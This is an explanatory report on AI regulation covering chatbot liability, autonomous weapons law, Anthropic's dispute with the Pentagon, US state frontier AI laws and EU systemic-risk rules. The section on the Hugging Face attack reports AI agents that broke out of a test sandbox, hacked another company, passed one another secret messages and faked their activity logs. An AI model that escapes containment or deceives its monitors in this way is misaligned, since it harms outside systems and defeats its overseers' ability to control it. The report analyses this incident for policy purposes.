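The last presumption may help most in a suicide case, because a family can't inspect a model's training. The rule about mandatory safety requirements will help less, since the EU's AI Act does not class most companion chatbots as high-risk and so sets few safety requirements for them. The company can try to rebut a presumption of causation with evidence like OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

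The directive doesn't resolve the difficulty about design and content. Its preamble states that information is not a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its replies are information too. The family would answer that the defect lies in the software that produces them. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

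## Autonomous weapons: legal review and the Geneva talks

The law of war allows some killing, unlike the laws on medical devices, cars and chatbots. An autonomous weapon makes it harder to settle whom an army may kill and who decides, because its software chooses the target after a person launches it.

Civilian AI laws do little to regulate autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its preamble says international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on a system's use, so if a company sells a battlefield drone's vehicle-recognition software to a police force, the Act and its usual classification rules apply to the police version.

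### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons have no agreed legal definition. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva since 2017. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines them slightly more broadly as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. That could include a simple device that fires when a sensor detects heat or movement, even if it identifies nothing.

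Neither definition mentions AI. For decades, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. These guns worry few people because they fire at missiles, usually far from civilians, and a sailor watches and can switch them off. A drone that searches a district for an hour and attacks any vehicle resembling a tank is more troubling. If a pilot picks the target and the software only steers the drone for the last few seconds, the drone usually falls outside the definitions.

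### Three rules for every attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, such as tanks and ammunition stores. They must spare civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The treaty requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Software may become very good at recognising tanks from the air, but recognising that a soldier is trying to surrender is much harder because it depends on what the soldier intends.

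Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. Destroying an empty lorry would not justify killing a family, but destroying the headquarters directing an offensive might justify some civilian deaths. A target's value also changes during a battle, so a value programmed into a drone before launch may be wrong by the time it attacks.

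Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. A pilot can call off an attack until the last moment, but when nobody is watching an autonomous weapon, the commander has to take most precautions before launch, for example by limiting where and for how long it may search.

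### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that is party to the treaty to review any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have this duty, including Russia and China. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

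Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Test results matter most for the question of whether a weapon is indiscriminate. For example, a commander could not lawfully use a drone near a road if it attacks buses as often as tanks.

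Article 36 sets no pass mark and does not specify which tests a state must run. No outside body checks the review, the state does not have to publish it, and few states have disclosed a formal procedure. The state reviews the weapon for its normal or expected use, much as the EU's AI Act relies on a system's intended purpose.

With most weapons, reviewers can leave the choice of targets to the commander who later uses the weapon. But an autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice, so reviewers have to consider how well it will choose targets in places they have not seen. Updates also make review difficult, because the treaty doesn't specify how much retraining turns an approved drone into a new weapon that needs another review.

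### The Pentagon's rules

US policy is more detailed. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials say the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that a person need not approve every attack. A commander may therefore exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a drone that then finds its own targets. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

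Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in each review. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

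The directive's rules on testing fit the problem well. Tests must be realistic and must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. Testers must check it again after significant changes, including those caused by machine learning.

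But the directive sets no maximum error rate, and the military buys, tests and approves its own weapons. The test results are often secret. An independent Pentagon office oversees realistic testing as one internal check, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a new version of the directive in 2026. As late as July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the directive's definitions needed an update. The Pentagon has instead changed who manages these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command. Because the directive is internal policy,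 the Pentagon could relax it without asking Congress.

Congress has mainly added reporting duties. The annual defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. These duties make it harder to weaken the rules quietly, but none sets a minimum level of human control or a maximum error rate.

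### A drone that passes its range tests

Suppose an army tests a drone that searches for tanks. On the test range, the drone finds nearly all the tanks and attacks none of 300 civilian vehicles. The testers can be 95% confident that it would attack fewer than about 1% of civilian vehicles in similar conditions.

The army sends several of these drones to a district that contains 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. With an error rate of 1%, they would attack about 10 civilian vehicles, as many as there are tanks. About half of their attacks could therefore hit civilian vehicles, even if the drones had a perfect score on the range.

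The enemy then sets out 20 inflatable tanks, with heaters inside to imitate engines. The law of war allows decoys and camouflage, although it forbids soldiers from pretending to be civilians in order to kill. The range test did not include decoys, so it did not measure how often the drones will attack them. If the drones can't tell decoys from tanks, only a third of the apparent tanks they attack will be real.

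Attacking a decoy brings almost no military advantage, but it endangers civilians living nearby as much as attacking a real tank would. A commander who knows about the decoys should therefore expect only about a third as much military advantage from each attack. That could make attacks near houses disproportionate, even if such attacks were previously lawful.

| Legal question | What the range test shows |
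| --- | --- |
| Is the weapon indiscriminate by nature? | It probably isn't, in conditions like those on the range |
| Will it distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles in this district? | The likely error rate, if the vehicles and surroundings are similar |
| Would this attack cause excessive civilian harm? | Very little, because the answer depends on who is nearby and what the target is worth that day |
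| Did the commander take every feasible precaution? | Only what the commander should have known about the weapon's limits |

The army could repeat the test with decoys, and Directive 3000.09 would require it to do something similar. This could reveal the weakness before anyone died. But the enemy can examine crashed drones and then build better decoys, so the error rate may rise soon after the test. Pedestrians don't try to fool driverless cars, which is one reason why Waymo's past injury rate is a better guide to its future rate than a weapon's test score is to its performance in its next battle.

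A commander can partly make up for this uncertainty by sending the drones only to areas with very few civilians, or by having a person confirm each target on video. That person might also mistake a decoy for a tank, but could notice the house beside it.

### Bans for some weapons and rules for the rest

Many states want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC's version would prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, and require human control over the rest, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president renewed their joint call for binding rules in August 2026.

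JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes a weapon as unpredictable if its operator cannot predict the outcome of using force. Evaluations could help enforce a treaty banning such weapons. Testers could run the same mission several hundred times, varying the weather and traffic, and count how often the weapon attacked something its operator had not expected it to attack. The treaty would still have to define how much unpredictability to allow.

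The case for the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people does not depend on accuracy. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST objects that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". That objection applies even to a drone that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, so no test result could overcome it. Opponents of a ban can reply that an accurate machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is also not entirely clear, since a drone that attacks a tank usually kills the crew.

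The ICRC would regulate the remaining weapons by limiting their targets, the area they search, how long they operate and how many attacks they make. It would also require a person to supervise them and be able to intervene. An inspector could check many of these limits without predicting how the software would behave in battle, so they are easier to enforce than a general requirement that the weapons be reliable.

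States disagree about how much human involvement to require. The ICRC wants "meaningful human control", which suggests that someone can affect what the weapon does after launch. The US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is easier to satisfy with decisions made before launch. Experts at the Geneva talks have discussed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise.

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that some participants objected when a draft left out previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. That language matters for safety testing because a treaty that requires reliability gives states a reason to agree on how to measure it.

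### The November 2026 conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

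On 29 October, before the conference, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. An instrument need not be a binding treaty, so the vote overstates support for one. According to JURIST, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

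The main positions were as follows:

- **States seeking a treaty.** Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group and wanted to finish negotiations within a year. They argued that states had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting.
- **The United States.** It preferred voluntary guidelines to new prohibitions.
- **Russia.** It argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and it objected to negotiations of any kind.
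- **China.** It was not among the five countries that opposed the October resolution, and it has supported a ban in principle since 2018. But its definition of the weapons it would ban is very narrow, and includes only those that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November after an all-night session. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters first agreed that the protocol could also contain non-binding parts, and then stopped calling it a protocol. At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.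 By 3.30 a.m. the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The group of experts now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. The states will then decide whether to make it legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, calls this outcome a collapse of the treaty talks, but the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward".

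After more than ten years of discussion, the new mandate goes a little further than the old one. According to the UN (2025), the experts previously had only to "consider and formulate" a set of elements for an instrument, and now they have to produce the instrument itself. The United States or Russia could still block the result in 2028, and the mandate does not require states to limit their weapons in the meantime.

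States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter, because no single country could veto it. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason, especially if the weapons prove useful in defence.

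### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how an army uses its software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold them to the US military under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

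On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's main concern was that Anthropic's restrictions, which were partly technical and partly contractual, could make a military operation fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that Claude had more than once declined requests from government users.

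Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier.

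On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views. It held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors work on, but the wider penalties remain blocked.

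Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, and the Pentagon did not need a test result to exclude it. Anthropic's terms were stricter than the law because "any lawful use" includes autonomous attacks, for which US law sets no maximum error rate. People can reasonably object to leaving such limits to a company, because voters can't remove its managers and software that refuses an order during a battle could get soldiers killed. The limit is also weak because it works only while the military needs that supplier.

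On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

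## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws to address the risk that a general-purpose AI model will help cause mass casualties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. All three grew out of a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. The three laws omit that ban and mainly require companies to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents.

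### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Its main duties concerned "critical harm", which could take four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
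- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as mass casualties.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises what SB 1047 required. Before training a model, a developer needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep the results and make reasonable efforts to install safeguards. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

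A bad test result could therefore have made a release illegal, although a court would have had to decide what level of risk was unreasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local (2026). Newsom was less dismissive, writing in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models by size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he thought it lacked an empirical basis.

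The point about size is good, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same compute threshold. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in requiring less of the companies above the threshold. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer has to publish some documents, which is a much smaller burden than a blocked release.

### The evidence dilemma

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Their June 2025 report (Bommasani et al.) based its principles on "trust but verify", meaning that the government would trust companies to manage their own risks but collect enough information to check on them.

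This was a response to what the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 had called the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on weak evidence may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late.

Disclosure partly solves this problem, because companies already know things about their models that the government does not. The experts gave the example of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. They also recommended judging models by marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

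The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the emphasis on transparency partly to the political fight over SB 1047. Legislators also removed much of the verification from SB 53 to reduce opposition. According to the Assembly committee, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases where someone had already been hurt.

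### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Running continuously at 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach that number. The EU's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models is a tenth as high. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

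A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident and have one of four causes, the second and third of which share a paragraph in AGORA's copy of the law:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
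- The model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model, again with no meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and from lawful activity by the federal government. Its findings do not explain why the casualty threshold is 50.

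### What developers must publish and report

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works). When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

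Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Three require actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights; death or injury caused by loss of control of a model; and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report this deception even if it harms no one, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

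The reports are confidential, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so it probably deters less than bad publicity would.

### How New York and Illinois compare

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of agreed amendments. These replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois then used the same template for SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

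| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or copied from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
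| Ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks from 2028 |

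The "copied" models in the table are made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the rule on these models, which would have addressed part of Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models. None of the current laws has a similar rule.

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences between New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 as minor but meaningful. New York requires large developers to register and disclose their main owners, and a state office can write detailed rules without new legislation (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). California protects whistleblowers, while the RAISE Act does not mention them. Illinois also requires yearly independent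 audits from 2028.

### What remains of the duty to avoid unreasonable risk

None of the three laws expressly requires developers to avoid unreasonable risk. The RAISE Act originally included two such duties: the ban on dangerous releases and, according to Baker McKenzie, a requirement for appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Now a developer must follow its own framework and must not mislead the public about it. SB 53's findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings do not create a legal duty.

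Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its framework, but the law sets no minimum for how good the framework must be. Brookings argues that the catastrophic risk standard turns abstract debates about AI safety into a duty of care that courts can evaluate, which seems too generous to SB 53. The Assembly committee more accurately says that developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which the government requires honest disclosure and lets others judge the product. The comparison is limited because victims of an attack, unlike investors, do not choose to take the risk.

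Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

### Three events and the 50-casualty threshold

Suppose a model gives a poisoner expert help with a chemical weapon, and 12 people die. The developer would probably not have to report the deaths. They fall below the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the event is not a loss of control because the model did what its user asked. If another 39 people were seriously injured, the event would meet the threshold. A lawyer could argue that the 12 people died from a catastrophic risk that killed fewer people than it might have, but that is a strained reading of the text. The duty to plan is broader than the duty to report. If the same help could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, the developer's framework has to cover the danger before anyone dies.

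Suppose a hundred people in different places die by suicide after long conversations with the same model. The total exceeds 50, but each death is a separate incident. Even if a court treated one faulty software update as the incident, or legislators changed the casualty threshold, the deaths would not fit any of the four causes, because encouraging suicide is generally not murder or assault. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, may apply instead.

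A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals is the hardest of the three to classify. It fits the second cause if an AI agent runs the attack with no meaningful human oversight, but probably not if criminals choose the hospitals and supervise the agent, however many patients die. SB 1047 would have covered both cases.

Investigators would also have to count the deaths. Patients would die because ambulances had to travel further or surgeons had to postpone operations, and the attack would not appear on any death certificate. Suppose 400 patients would normally have died in the affected hospitals during the shutdown, and 460 did. The best estimate is 60 extra deaths, but because of random variation the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 100. Investigators could be confident that the attack had killed people, but not that it had killed more than 50. Serious injuries and property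 damage might put the harm over one of the thresholds, but the developer may not know that within the 15 days allowed in California or the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois.

### Tests without a pass mark

All three laws require developers to describe how they test for dangerous capabilities, but none specifies a test or a passing score. Gluck points out that the California and New York laws leave open how much testing is enough to comply.

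This puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer might promise not to release a model if it raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points. It would then break the law if it released a model that exceeded that limit. A developer that promises only to "consider uplift studies where appropriate" can hardly break the law at all, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording.

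A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and sets no waiting period before the change applies. A company whose model exceeded a threshold could apparently raise the threshold, release the model and publish its justification afterwards. The publication requirement offers some protection, but the company would not need anyone's permission.

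The RAISE Act as passed would have made developers' tests easier to check by requiring records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward. Like California's law, the amended act requires published summaries, which may not be detailed enough for anyone to find a mistake.

Whether a company has violated SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk, which the group said should have triggered protections against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI disputed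 this interpretation. A court would have to determine what OpenAI had promised to settle the dispute, but would not need to decide whether the model was dangerous.

A company's own threshold can still have consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and the company paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 gives the Attorney General grounds to sue if a company commits to such a step in its framework and then doesn't take it.

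### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated computer environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used two models, one of them unreleased. They were taking a cybersecurity test and were apparently looking for the answers. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Nobody was hurt. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

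An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but less certain conclusion in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Since nobody was injured, only the deception category could apply. They thought the law's exception did not cover the test, because OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and it would be even harder to show that the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

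The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks like an attempt to get around monitoring, but whether it also shows a greater risk of mass casualties is a matter of judgement. That is a poor condition for a reporting duty, because officials would need the details of an incident to make the judgement, and they are entitled to a report only if the condition is already met.

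Even this information came from researchers OpenAI had chosen to admit. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A formal report under SB 53 might have given the state less information, because the law requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

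Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own initiative or a company's controls failed critically, even if nobody was hurt. The attack fits both descriptions, but the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as under SB 53.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Attorney General has announced an investigation into the attack, but California does not appear to have penalised any developer under SB 53. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

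### Is transparency enough?

Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the reporting thresholds as far too high for a duty that burdens companies so little. If a model helps kill more than 50 people, the government will hear about it even if no law requires a report. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. They also want investigators to be able to demand details.

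Another criticism is that disclosure rules do not require companies to be careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants chatbot companies to have a duty of care. If Congress extended a duty like that to frontier models, it would restore the part of SB 1047 that the later laws left out. A company could then be liable for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, even if it had described those safeguards honestly.

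*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, defends the states' approach. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Progress since 2024 supports part of this argument, since a law written then might have required tests that today's models pass easily or recognise as tests.

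But the argument is weaker against better incident reporting, which does not require legislators to predict the technology. A rule that developers must report every unauthorised intrusion by their models into someone else's computers would probably not become outdated soon. The Hugging Face attack, the most informative incident of SB 53's first year, fell outside the law's reporting rules, which also undermines the claim that disclosure will supply the evidence for later laws.

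### Questions for the states

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting these laws into practice. It calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. Several contributors have close ties to the law and the industry. One helped lead the 2025 expert group and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

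Using a $500 million revenue threshold to decide which companies the law covers makes coverage easy to verify, but it leaves out a new company that has raised billions of dollars from investors and sold very little. Such a company could train a model as capable as any competitor's without having to publish a framework. A revenue test protects small businesses well, but it is a poor measure of whether a company can afford safety work.

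A state could also ask for more detailed frameworks, in which each developer names its tests, the results that would trigger action, and the action it would then take. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but it would be much easier to tell whether they had followed their frameworks. California's Attorney General might achieve some of this by challenging vague frameworks, although SB 53 gives little guidance on when a description is too vague.

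The states also have to decide how to sort the incident reports they receive. A broader reporting duty would produce more reports of minor events, and an office with few AI specialists could miss an important one among them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to develop its capacity for evaluation. They also warn that AI that fully automates AI research could lead to very rapid progress inside a company. SB 53's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use might give the state some warning, but a company can propose a different reporting schedule, and three months could be too long to wait.

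California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It can propose criteria based on capabilities instead of computation, but only the legislature can adopt them.

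## The EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act classifies AI by its intended use, but it also classifies general-purpose models by how powerful they are and puts the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". The US state laws mainly make developers publish their own plans and follow them, whereas the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks. A company that honestly describes poor safeguards can therefore still break the Act.

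The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

### Which models have systemic risk

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the EU's initial threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then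 came from a handful of companies.

Developers can estimate the computation for a typical language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, competed with leading American models even though its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. That figure follows from the 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) it trained on and the roughly 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) it uses for each token. The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses DeepSeek as a problem for a fixed compute threshold.

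The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Commission considers the model's size, training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

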